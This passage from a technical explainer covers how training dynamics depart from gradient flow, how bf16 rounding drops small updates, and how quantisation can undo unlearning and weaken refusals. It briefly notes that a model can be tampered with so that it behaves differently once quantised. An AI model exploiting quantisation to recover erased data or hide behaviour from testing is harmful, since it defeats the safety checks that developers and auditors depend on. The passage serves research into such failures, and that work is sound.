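| Positive (here 1, so m = −1) | η < qε\|m\| | 0.0018 |
| Zero | η < qε / T | 0.00018 |
| Negative (here −1, so m = 1) | η < qεm / (e^(mT) − 1) | 0.00000008 |

Network losses belong in the last row, where the guarantee would require about 120 million steps. Elkabetz and Cohen argue that this estimate is usually far too pessimistic. They study networks whose activation functions are homogeneous, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, as with ReLU. When such a network starts from weights near zero, the smallest curvature along the flow's path is much less negative than at arbitrary points, especially towards the end of training. For deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, they use this to prove that gradient descent efficiently reaches a global minimum from almost any random start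 near zero, provided the data have been standardised. In their experiments with simple networks, reducing the learning rate often changed the path only slightly.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run that violates it may still follow the flow. It is also strict, since in the first row of the table it always requires η to be below 1/β, at most half the value at which descent becomes unstable. Many training runs use an η well above that.

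### How training reaches the edge of stability

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that networks trained by gradient descent on their full dataset typically go through the same sequence. First the sharpness rises while the loss falls, which they called progressive sharpening. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, the loss and the gradient begin to fluctuate, sometimes violently. The sharpness then hovers near 2/η while the loss continues to fall on average, a regime called the edge of stability.

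The quadratic example suggests that descent should diverge there. A loss with two weights, similar to one that Berthier (2026) analyses in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows why it doesn't:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.01y.

The loss has a valley along x = 0, and the sharpness on the valley floor is y. The second term pulls y upwards. With η = 0.1, the threshold is y = 20.

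1. While y is below 20, x shrinks towards zero and y rises by about 0.001 per step. This is progressive sharpening.
2. When y passes 20, each step multiplies x by a number below −1. The weights bounce from one side of the valley to the other, and the bounce grows.
3. The gradient with respect to y is x²/2 − 0.01. Once x is larger than about 0.14 in size, this becomes positive and descent starts to lower y.
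4. When y falls below 20, the bounce shrinks, the downward push on y weakens, and y starts to rise again.

Researchers call this cycle self-stabilisation. Gradient flow never enters it, because in the flow x simply keeps shrinking while y keeps rising.

The same mechanism works in a network. Let w̄ be the centre of the bounce, u its direction and x its size. If u is the sharpest direction, the average of the gradients at the two ends is approximately

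∇L(w̄) + (x²/2) ∇S(w̄).

The parts of the two gradients that cause the bounce cancel, and what remains is the ordinary gradient plus a push towards lower sharpness.

### Flows that allow for the bounce

Several newer models stay smooth by following the centre of the bounce instead of the weights themselves. Cohen and colleagues introduced central flow in 2025. For one sharp direction it is

dw̄/dt = −η [∇L(w̄) + (σ²/2) ∇S(w̄)],

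where a unit of time is one descent step and σ² is the average squared size of the bounce. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and central flow is the same as gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² takes whatever value stops the sharpness from rising, which is 0.02 in the example above. When several directions are sharp, a matrix replaces σ², and finding it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step.

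Cohen and colleagues derived central flow heuristically, and Berthier identifies a setting in which it is the limit of gradient descent. In this setting, the loss is the sum of a steep valley and a weak slope of size ε along it. The weights bounce at every step, complete a self-stabilisation cycle in roughly 1/√ε steps (100 for ε = 0.0001) and drift along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps (10,000). As ε shrinks, these timescales move further apart and the slow drift approaches central flow. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence, since the method doesn't bound the error. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path never exceeds the sharpness threshold, which Berthier notes can fail in artificial examples.

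Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, gives the size of the bounce its own equation,

dx/dt = (S(w̄) − 2/η) x,

in units where one descent step takes a time η. The centre follows the average gradient at the two ends, and the direction u turns towards the sharpest direction. Because the bounce needs time to grow, the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then oscillates around it, as it does in real runs. Central flow holds it exactly at the threshold.

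Rod flow treats two consecutive sets of weights as the ends of a rod. The original version worked only if it started after the turbulent onset of the edge of stability. In a later paper, Regis and Chewi (2026), *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, the same researchers traced the fault to the rod's length, which had included the steady drift of training as well as the bounce. The corrected equations are

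dw̄/dt = −η ḡ and dδ/dt = η Δg − 2δ,

where δ is half the rod, ḡ is the average of the gradients at its ends, and Δg is half their difference. They also found that central flow is approximately rod flow averaged over the self-stabilisation cycles. In a run with two sharp directions, averaging over 250 steps reduced the normalised distance between the two descriptions of the bounce from 0.69 to 0.06.

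| Model | What it follows | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | The weights | Training well below the threshold | The edge of stability |
| Central flow | The average over many cycles | The long-run path and the average loss | The overshoot and fluctuations at the onset |
| Edge flow | The centre, direction and size of the bounce | The overshoot and the later cycles | The exact timing of the cycles |
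| Corrected rod flow | The midpoint and ends of the bounce | The onset and the later cycles | Accuracy falls as more directions become sharp |

Regis and Chewi compared these models on three small image classifiers, each trained on 5,000 images. All the repaired flows stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the real path than gradient flow. Corrected rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best model on two of the networks, but central flow was slightly closer on the third, a vision transformer. In a longer run, the tracking error rose about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold and doubled again when a third did. The flows for Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately, were twenty to thirty times more accurate than their smooth counterpart on two networks and about six times more accurate on the other.

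The largest of these networks had 156,710 weights, and every run used the full dataset at each step. Regis and Chewi have no proof that the flows track gradient descent, and they leave the extension to mini-batches for future work. Applying even a repaired flow to a large language model therefore means extrapolating from these experiments.

Marion's experiments also show that a flow can match the loss of gradient descent without closely matching its weights. On a small convolutional network, edge flow and central flow both predicted the training loss well, and their loss curves coincided. But in weight space, the two flows were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either flow reaches the same weights as gradient descent.

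An analyst also has to decide which weights to examine. A saved checkpoint lies at one end of the bounce, where the loss is higher than at the centre by about ½x²S, where x is the distance from the centre and S is the sharpness. With a sharpness of 100 and a distance of 0.03, the difference is 0.045. The flow describes the weights at the centre, so testing the network there tests a different model from the saved one.

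### How rounding starts the bounce

In the two-weight example, if x is exactly zero it stays zero, and y rises past 20 without a bounce. A bounce occurs only if something disturbs x. Regis and Chewi found that rounding caused the disturbance in their runs.

During the stable phase, the component of each step along the sharpest direction would shrink almost to nothing in exact arithmetic. In noise-free simulations of the flows, it fell by more than fifty orders of magnitude before the sharpness reached the threshold. In actual fp32 runs, it levelled off at around 10⁻⁸, because the program rounds the weights each time it stores them. As evidence that rounding is the cause, Regis and Chewi report that the level was the same for learning rates that differed by several orders of magnitude, and that repeating the run in fp64 lowered it by about eight orders of magnitude, as their model of rounding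 predicts.

The fp64 runs began to self-stabilise later but settled at the same size of bounce. If the sharpness rises steadily past the threshold, the logarithm of the bounce's growth factor is proportional to the square of the time since the crossing. A bounce that starts at 10⁻⁸ must grow by a factor of e^16.1 to reach 0.1, and one that starts at 10⁻¹⁶, as in fp64, must grow by a factor of e^34.5. The delay should be roughly √(34.5/16.1) ≈ 1.5 times as long in fp64, and the overshoot in sharpness should be about 1.5 times as large.

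The overshoot can cause a spike in the loss. When the bounce finally becomes large, it abruptly turns the path of the centre, and finite steps follow the turn poorly. In Marion's tests on a small three-layer network, a larger initial bounce reduced both the overshoot and the spike. More precise arithmetic leaves a smaller initial bounce, so it could make the first spike worse, though this would need a direct test.

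Marion could also suppress the spike by solving the edge-flow equations with eight small steps for every step of gradient descent. The bounce still settled at the same size, but the solution with larger steps better matched the frequency of gradient descent's oscillations. An accurate solution of the flow can therefore be a poor forecast of the spikes in a real run.

### Adding the noise of mini-batches

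Most developers compute each gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Theorists often model it with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds continuous random noise to gradient flow:

dX = −∇L(X) dt + √(ηΣ(X)) dW.

Here Σ is the covariance of the mini-batch gradients, and W is Brownian motion, which models a particle jostled at random. The equation is meant to reproduce the distribution of many runs rather than the path of one.

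The quadratic loss shows when it succeeds. If the gradient noise has variance s², the weight's variance eventually settles at

ηs² / (c(2 − ηc)) for SGD and ηs² / (2c) for the SDE.

With learning rate η = 0.1 and curvature c = 1, the weight's variance is about 5% larger under SGD than under the SDE. At c = 15 it is four times as large. Above c = 20 SGD diverges, but the SDE still predicts that the weight will settle.

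Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*, give examples where standard models get the escape from a point wrong. They ran SGD on simple quadratic functions with a learning rate of 2.1, averaging over 1,000 runs. SGD escaped from a minimum, but the SDE above stayed there. So did a second-order version, which adds (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss to correct for the finite step. The second-order version also stayed at a saddle point, from which SGD escaped easily. (At a saddle, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.)

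A learning rate of 2.1 and curvatures of 1 and −1 are enough to explain this. At the minimum, SGD multiplies the distance by 1 − 2.1 = −1.1 at each step, so the weights overshoot by more each time, while both SDEs pull them inwards. In the downward direction of the saddle, SGD multiplies the distance by 3.1. The second-order model's average growth rate is 1 − 2.1/2 = −0.05, because its correction is slightly stronger than the downhill slope, so it pulls the weights back towards the saddle. A learning rate of 0.1 with curvatures of 21 and −21 would have the same effect.

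Li and colleagues correct the model by including the Hessian in both the drift and the noise. An extension of their equation to complex numbers reproduces the distribution of SGD exactly on quadratic losses under certain conditions, such as when the noise and the curvature have the same principal directions. A real loss is only approximately quadratic near a point, so the match there should be good but not exact.

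### When the softmax runs out of digits

Gradient flow can also fail because a gradient that is positive in exact arithmetic rounds to zero. Suppose that a classifier chooses between two classes and the correct one leads by a score gap g. The softmax then gives the correct class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, is

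L = ln(1 + e^(−g)).

In exact arithmetic this is always positive, and a larger gap always reduces it, so the flow keeps widening the gap for ever. A number format with p significant bits (including the leading 1) rounds 1 + e^(−g) to 1 once e^(−g) is no larger than 2^(−p), that is, when

g ≥ p ln 2.

This limit is about 5.5 in bf16, 7.6 in fp16, 16.6 in fp32 and 36.7 in fp64. Beyond it, the program assigns the correct class a probability of exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient with respect to that class's score are both zero. The gradient for the other class may be nonzero if the program stores e^(−g) separately, but it is tiny. Software often computes the softmax in fp32 even when the rest of the network runs in bf16, so the limit depends on the format used to calculate the loss.

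How soon training reaches the limit depends on the network. If the gap is the network's only weight, gradient flow starting from zero takes about 260 units of training time to reach the bf16 limit and about 17 million to reach the fp32 limit. A deeper network can reach it much faster. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, increasing every weight by 30% multiplies every score by 1.69. This raises a gap of 10 to 16.9, which is past the fp32 limit, without changing any predictions.

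Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this failure softmax collapse and connect it with grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but answers correctly on new data only much later. They argue that once the network has fitted its training data, the gradient mostly scales up the scores, which lowers the loss without changing the predictions and so delays generalisation. Without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, the scores grow until the softmax collapses and learning stops before the network generalises.

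They tested this explanation with two changes to training. One replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, which prevented the collapse and allowed the networks to generalise without regularisation. The other removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the weights, and the networks then generalised quickly. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between large scores and stalled learning would be. The experiments used small tasks that researchers use to study grokking, so they don't establish how often softmax collapse affects large models.

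### Which conclusions survive

Safety researchers would like to know which of several possible solutions training will choose, since two networks can fit the same data and behave differently elsewhere. Gradient flow can give the wrong answer even for two weights. Regis and Chewi's first paper uses the loss

L(x, y) = √(1 + (xy)²),

which has its minimum value of 1 everywhere on both axes. At a minimum (0, y), the sharpness is y². Gradient flow keeps y² − x² constant, so from (0.1, 6) it ends almost exactly at (0, 6), where the sharpness is 36. With η = 0.1, descent can't settle at any minimum with a sharpness above 20. It bounces across the valley until y has fallen to about 4.5. Both solutions have the same loss, so the loss curve gives no warning that the flow chose a different one. Here rod flow follows descent closely, and gradient flow is reliable only if it leads to a minimum with a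 sharpness below 2/η.

Theorists have also used SDEs to argue that SGD prefers flat minima because noise drives it out of sharp ones. As Li and colleagues describe, some of these analyses find that the escape time grows exponentially with 1/η. But if ηc is 2.1, the distance from the minimum grows by 10% per step without continuing noise, so a displacement of 10⁻⁸ reaches 1 in about 193 steps. SGD may well prefer flat minima in both cases, but in the second the SDE gives the wrong cause and timescale.

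A related theorem covers classifiers with no hidden layers, trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. In exact arithmetic, gradient flow gradually turns the boundary towards the one with the widest margin between the classes. The theorem describes the limit of infinite training and infinite score gaps. In a program, the score gaps reach p ln 2 first, when the boundary may still be some way from the predicted one. An analyst should therefore measure the actual margin rather than infer it from the theorem.

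Flow models can also predict when an ability will appear. Saxe and colleagues (2014), for example, used gradient flow on deep linear networks to explain why learning can stay on a plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly. The smallest such network has two weights, a and b, and has to learn that their product is 1, with the loss ½(1 − ab)². If both weights start at 0.01, gradient flow predicts that the product will pass one half at a training time of

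½ ln(9,999) ≈ 4.6.

With η = 0.1, gradient flow predicts the jump just after step 46, and gradient descent reaches it at step 48. With η = 0.5, the flow predicts step 10 and descent takes 11. The sharpness S at the solution is 2, so ηS is 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Gradient flow therefore predicts this kind of timing fairly well even with the larger step size. The starting weights can matter more than the step size, since starting from 0.001 delays the jump to about step 69 with η = 0.1.

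Grokking is harder to forecast because rounding may stop learning before a network generalises. A gradient flow in exact arithmetic may then predict an ability that never appears in the actual run. Conversely, a developer who sees no sign of an ability after a long run might conclude that the training data can't produce it, when it would have emerged with another number format or a small penalty on the weights.

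### What to log

The most informative number is the sharpness times the learning rate, ηS. A program can estimate S by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. If ηS stays below 0.1, gradient descent and the flow differ by at most about half a per cent per step in the sharpest direction. Between 0.1 and 1, whether the flow is accurate enough depends on the conclusion being drawn from it. Above 1, the weights jump from side to side in that direction, and near 2 only a repaired flow is a reasonable model. Developers should log ηS throughout training, because lowering η also raises the threshold 2/η and can allow the sharpness to rise again.

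The threshold for ηS depends on the optimiser. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, is commonly set to 0.9. The threshold is then 38 if the software multiplies each new gradient by 0.1 before adding it to the average, and 3.8 if it adds the gradient in full. For Adam, the relevant sharpness is that of the Hessian after rescaling each weight as Adam does.

Mini-batches can make training unstable below the threshold for the full dataset. Suppose that η = 0.1 and that, in some direction, half the batches have a curvature of 2 and half have 26. The average curvature is 14, so ηS is 1.4, below the threshold of 2. But steps on these batches multiply the displacement from the minimum by 0.8 or −1.6 in random order, so its square grows by an average of 60% per step. Logging the curvature on individual batches would reveal this.

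A developer can test whether gradient flow describes a run by repeating it with smaller steps. The developer halves η, doubles the number of steps and compares the two runs at equal training time. If the flow is a good description, the distance between the runs is roughly the finer run's distance from the flow, and halving η again should halve it. The comparison should include the loss and the behaviour in question, such as the solution reached or the step at which an ability appears. For SGD, halving η also halves the effect of the noise in the SDE, so the developer has to halve the batch size too to keep the noise the same. With momentum or Adam, the running averages should cover the same training time in both runs, which means changing a decay rate of 0.9 to about 0.95 and one of 0.999 to 0.9995.

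The developer should also rerun part of the training at higher precision, starting from a checkpoint. It is normal for the rerun to reach the edge of stability somewhat later. Two long runs may also end with different weights because small differences have grown, so it helps to repeat the original run a few times with tiny changes to the starting weights and see how much the results vary. A change in behaviour well outside that range suggests that the arithmetic is affecting what the network learns. Developers can test for softmax collapse with less compute by counting the training examples whose loss is exactly zero and recomputing their losses in fp64 from the same scores.

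## Re-testing a model after its weights are rounded

After the main training, developers often adjust a language model's weights again, for example to make it refuse harmful requests or forget private data. These adjustments can be tiny. Even the smallest one changes the real-valued model, but a stored weight changes only if its new value rounds to a different number. Rounding can therefore remove part of a safety improvement from the file that the company releases, even though the full improvement is present in the weights used during training.

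### How a small update disappears

Near 0.02, bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts exactly on one of them can move by about 0.00006 in either direction before its stored value changes. An update of 0.000001 is lost to rounding. If the program keeps only the bf16 weight, every update starts from the same value, so even a million updates of this size would have no effect.

Most training programs avoid this by keeping master weights, an fp32 copy of the weights to which the optimiser adds each update. Near 0.02, fp32 numbers are only about 0.000000002 apart, so the copy records every step. The bf16 weight changes only after about 61 equal updates have accumulated in the copy. It then jumps by 0.00012, and the next jump takes about 122 more updates.

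Changes this small matter because training moves many weights in directions that add up. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs of size 1, with all its weights near 0.02. If every weight moves by 0.000001 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 0.004. Rounding the weights to bf16 moves each by up to 0.00006, but in unrelated directions, so the errors mostly cancel and typically change the sum by about 0.002.

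Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, showed this on a language model learning logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. After one training step with a learning rate of 0.000001, the model solved 84% of 64 puzzles with its fp32 weights, up from 17%. The bf16 copy stayed at 19% through three steps. Such a large gain from one step suggests that the model already had most of the ability and needed only a small adjustment, perhaps to use the required answer format.

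Some training programs store weights in bf16 and keep no fp32 master copy, so small updates are lost to rounding. An update smaller than 1/512 of the weight is always lost, and updates up to 1/256 are lost for some weights. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) examined 12 open codebases for training robot-control models. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stored the weights being trained in bf16 with no fp32 copy. Five of those nine trained only small add-on matrices, at learning rates high enough for full-sized updates to survive. In Singh's own runs without the copy, at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights were lost at every check.

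Adding the copy raised one model's success on simulated object-handling tasks from 89.0% to 97.7% at its default learning rate, and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a tenth of that rate. It raised a smaller model's success at its default rate by 10.2 percentage points, or by 4.2 when the robot re-planned more often. The smaller model's final training loss was 0.29 or 0.30 without the copy and 0.26 with it, so the problem was hard to detect from the loss. Developers who fine-tune a model for safety at a low learning rate could likewise see the loss fall even though most of their updates are lost.

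### How many stored weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning usually needs very low learning rates to stay stable, so its updates are especially likely to be lost to rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared the bf16 weights of five models before and after each training step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared models before and after whole training runs, including supervised fine-tuning runs, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

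| Source | Comparison | Stored weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | One step of reinforcement learning, learning rate 0.000003 | About 99% |
| Gao and Gao | One step of reinforcement learning, learning rate 0.000001 | 99.5–99.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | A whole run of reinforcement learning | 36–92% |
| Zhu and colleagues | A whole run of supervised fine-tuning | 0.6–18.8% |

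The results for single steps and whole runs are compatible only if the same weights keep changing or the changes often reverse. If a random 1% of the weights changed at each step, only about 2% would be untouched after 400 steps, but in a model trained for more than 3,000 steps, over a third of the weights still had their original values.

Researchers disagree about how much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute it to rounding. They found that about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, which contradicts an earlier explanation that most weights receive no gradient at all. Adam normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, and a learning rate of 0.000003 is too small to change most weights larger than about 0.001 once they are rounded. Based on the sizes of the weights alone, 95 to 98% should stay the same in one step.

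Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding hides small updates, and most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. But they argue that rounding can't fully explain the sparsity, because the optimiser works in fp32, where small updates should eventually add up. In their account, reinforcement learning keeps each version of the model close to the last, and the structure of the pretrained network directs the larger updates towards particular weights. Rounding then hides the smaller updates elsewhere. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60%, more than the 37 to 47% expected by chance.

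That comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, because rounding would also produce overlap. The five runs shared their starting weights, so the same small weights had narrow rounding cells in every run and were the most likely to change. A better baseline would compare weights of similar size. The overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated weight matrices in a way that preserved the network's function, but a rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret because that method typically uses higher learning rates. There is strong evidence that rounding causes most of the sparsity in a single step, but it is less clear which weights change over a whole run and why.

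If a weight is identical in two bf16 checkpoints, an auditor can rule it out as a source of any difference between the stored models. But the comparison is a poor guide to what training did, because the weight's master copy may have moved most of the way to the next bf16 value. Finding 70% of the weights unchanged therefore doesn't show that training affected only a small, separable part of the network.

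The comparison also has to be exact. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 would miss the smallest change to a weight near 0.001, because bf16 values there are about 0.000008 apart, but would detect any change to a weight near 0.02. Zhu and colleagues instead count two non-zero weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.1%, which for bf16 means their bits are identical.

### When the master weights drift from the tested model

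In reinforcement learning, the program that generates answers usually runs on a bf16 copy of the fp32 master weights. Gao and Gao found that this copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master because so few of its weights changed at each step.

Developers commonly check that the training program and the generating program assign similar probabilities to each answer. This check can't detect the lag, because the training program also rounds the master weights to bf16 before computing probabilities. In Gao and Gao's runs, the two programs' log-probabilities differed by about 0.01 per token, while those from the unrounded master weights and the bf16 copy came to differ by 0.10 to 0.45.

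The master weights can deteriorate during this lag. The gradient comes from the bf16 copy, so while the copy stays the same, the optimiser may keep moving the master weights in the same direction, well past the point where it helps. Gao and Gao converted one set of master weights, trained on programming problems, into four formats and tested each version.

| Released format | Programming problems solved |
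|---|---|
| bf16 | 58.5% |
| 8-bit floating point, converted from bf16 | 60.4% |
| fp16 | 16.5% |
| 8-bit floating point, converted from fp16 | 28.1% |

The fp16 version did worse because its higher precision preserved weight changes that the bf16 copy had hidden throughout training, so their effect on generated answers had never been tested. In five of nine runs, the master weights scored at least 12 points below their bf16 copy at some checkpoint, and in two runs they did so at the end.

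Gao and Gao's remedy has two parts. One is stochastic rounding, which chooses at random between the two nearest bf16 values. If the master weight θ lies between a lower value a and the next value a + s, the program stores

a + s with probability (θ − a)/s, and a otherwise.

A weight a quarter of the way from one storable value up to the next therefore rounds up a quarter of the time, and the average stored value equals θ. The other part is to compute the training loss on the same rounded copy. Without this step, training collapsed in several tests, including all four long runs with a related rounding method.

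Over 25 matched pairs of runs, the method scored more than one point higher in 18, about the same in six and lower in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. On one kind of logic puzzle it averaged 57% against 33%, although one of its four runs fell to 34% near the end. In the pair where it did worse, the model soon began to answer without reasoning. The lag had apparently prevented this by smoothing out sudden changes. Deliberately restoring some of that smoothing raised the score from 52% to 71%, compared with 67% for ordinary rounding. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and several comparisons used a single run of each method.

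### When the training and generating programs round differently

Qi and colleagues observed collapses caused by a rounding mismatch that grows with the length of the answer. If the probability of each token differs by 1% and the answer has 2,000 tokens, differences in random directions typically change the probability of the whole answer by a factor of about 1.6. If all the differences were in the same direction, the factor would be more than 400 million.

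One way to correct for the mismatch is to multiply each answer's contribution to the gradient by

π(y) / μ(y),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y in the training program and μ(y) its probability in the generating program. This makes the gradient right on average, but a few answers can receive enormous weights. Developers therefore cap or discard large ratios, or apply a separate ratio to each token. In Qi and colleagues' tests, token-level ratios only delayed the collapse that whole-answer ratios prevented. They also noticed that the mismatch grew before each collapse, so developers may be able to use it as an early warning.

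The training and generating programs may also round intermediate results in different places, as fused and unfused attention do. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) trained four models from the Qwen family with ordinary bf16 software, and all four improved and then collapsed. Training stayed stable when they made the training program round in the same places as the generating program in three parts of the network. Making this change only in the part that encodes token positions also kept training stable in every run.

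Measured at fixed weights, that smaller change reduced the average mismatch by 22% in one model, 9% in another and only 3% in a third. The average size of the mismatch therefore doesn't determine whether training collapses. Ke and colleagues found that the values affected by the change are unevenly spread within their rounding cells. The rounding errors in those values might therefore tend to push in the same direction instead of cancelling, but the experiments don't establish that this caused the collapse.

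| Remedy | Result | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct each token's probability | Delayed the collapse | About 25% more training computation |
| Correct the whole answer's probability | Stable | The same extra computation, and slower learning |
| Use fp16 in both programs | Stable, with the best results in Qi and colleagues' tests | Very large or small numbers can fall outside fp16's range |
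| Generate answers in fp32 | Stable | Generation takes nearly three times as long |
| Align rounding in the position encoding | Stable in four models | 0.9–2.0% more training computation |
| Use one batch-invariant program for both tasks | Stable, with no mismatch | Gives up the faster generating program |

Fp16 also helped in a 14-billion-weight model and in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Mixture-of-experts models have an extra source of mismatch, because a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. The training program can avoid this by reusing the choices recorded during generation. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that reusing the choices slowed the researchers' own training system by 1.9% and another framework by 32%.

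Neither fp16 nor aligned rounding removes the lag of the master weights. Fp16's finer spacing preserves more of the updates, but some still vanish.

### How quantisation undoes unlearning

Companies often release models in 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and the rounding cells then become much wider. A simple quantiser with N bits computes

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1).

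If the largest weight is 0.16, the step Δ is 0.00125 in 8 bits and 0.02 in 4 bits. Suppose safety training moves a weight from 0.047 to 0.049. Rounding to 8 bits turns these values into 0.0475 and 0.04875, but rounding to 4 bits turns both into 0.04.

This is a particular problem for unlearning, which trains a model to forget specified data without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning methods make small changes to the weights to protect the model's other abilities. Three common benchmarks use learning rates between 0.00000001 and 0.00001, whereas Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 at up to 0.0003.

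In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model that had memorised the Harry Potter novels. One unlearning method raised the model's loss on the novels while keeping its predictions on other material close to the original model's. The researchers then gave each version the start of a passage and scored from 0 to 100 how closely its continuation matched the book.

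| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The paper summarises this as an increase in retained knowledge from 13% to about 89%. The two percentages seem to use different baselines, because 13.0 is 13% of the original model's full-precision score and 75.6 is 89% of its 4-bit score. If both are measured against the full-precision score, retention rises from 13% to 76%. The model trained without the novels shows that quantisation doesn't create the knowledge. Across all the methods that protected other abilities, average retention rose from 21% to 83%. On a second dataset, of news articles, two more sophisticated 4-bit quantisers gave nearly the same results as simple rounding.

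Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Most weights round to the same values as in the original model, which retains information from the novels even after quantisation. Zhang and colleagues also say that a change must exceed Δ, the width of a rounding cell, to have any effect, but this condition is too strict. If weights are spread evenly within their cells and Δ is 0.02, a change of 0.0001 moves 0.5% of them into the next cell. Each of those weights then changes by 0.02, which is 200 times the original change. Quantisation therefore replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large, scattered ones, and testing the quantised model is the only way to find out how much of the unlearning survives.

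Their defence, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer weights. It finds the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the data to forget, and trains only those parts, at a higher learning rate. With the unlearning method in the table, SURE scored 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 in 4 bits, so the unlearning survived. But the score on questions about material the model should have kept fell from 46.5 to 35.5 with quantisation. With another unlearning method, SURE reduced the truthfulness test score from 35.1 to 0.2. The researchers also describe SURE as very sensitive to its settings.

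One could also apply Gao and Gao's principle to unlearning by computing the loss on the quantised weights during training. The optimiser would then keep updating the weights until the quantised model had forgotten the data. This would need testing, particularly because users may quantise a model in different ways.

### Safety behaviour after quantisation

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also changes its weights by limited amounts, so quantisation might weaken refusals too. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and measured accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. OSTQuant is an existing quantiser that transforms the numbers before rounding to reduce the error. The researchers' addition to it, CAQ, keeps the output probabilities close to those of the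 safety-trained model and away from those of the model before fine-tuning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | 4 bits, simple rounding | 4 bits, OSTQuant | 4 bits, CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 36.5 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Simple rounding cut the models' accuracy on ordinary tasks by about half, so their low safety scores don't show much about safety in particular. The results for OSTQuant are more informative. Llama-2's safety score fell by only 1.1 points, while Llama-3.1's fell by 5.1, or about 40% of what it had gained from fine-tuning. Llama-3.1's average on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.7 points.

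SafetyBench tests whether a model recognises the safe answer, but a model can do that and still comply with a harmful request, so a refusal test has to use actual requests. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used them to test versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat whose refusals had been weakened by further fine-tuning, in most cases on data that included harmful examples. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6% after quantisation to 8 bits, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

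Tan and colleagues chose the quantiser's settings with an additional objective that pushed the activations for harmful requests away from those for harmless ones, so rounding alone didn't produce that recovery. The models in the main comparison ran in floating point, so that comparison doesn't show what ordinary 8-bit quantisation would have done. The result shows that the choice of quantiser can greatly affect refusals even at 8 bits, so "8-bit" alone doesn't fully describe a released model.

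Tests before quantisation can also miss deliberate tampering, since someone can make a model that behaves differently once quantised.

### The volume of low-loss weights

Why can a network tolerate rounding at all? Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, offers an explanation. It considers all the weights whose loss is within ε of the best achievable loss. For small ε, their volume is approximately

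V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The local learning coefficient applies the same idea to the neighbourhood of one trained network.

If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, so the low-loss weights form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's width by a factor of only 10. With a lower λ, the set of low-loss weights shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

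The volume also determines how many bits it takes to describe a good enough network. Picking out a region that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, the number of bits is log₂(1/V), which grows roughly like λ log₂(1/ε). Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into a theorem about sending n independent data points by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, the message can be made longer by only

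λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

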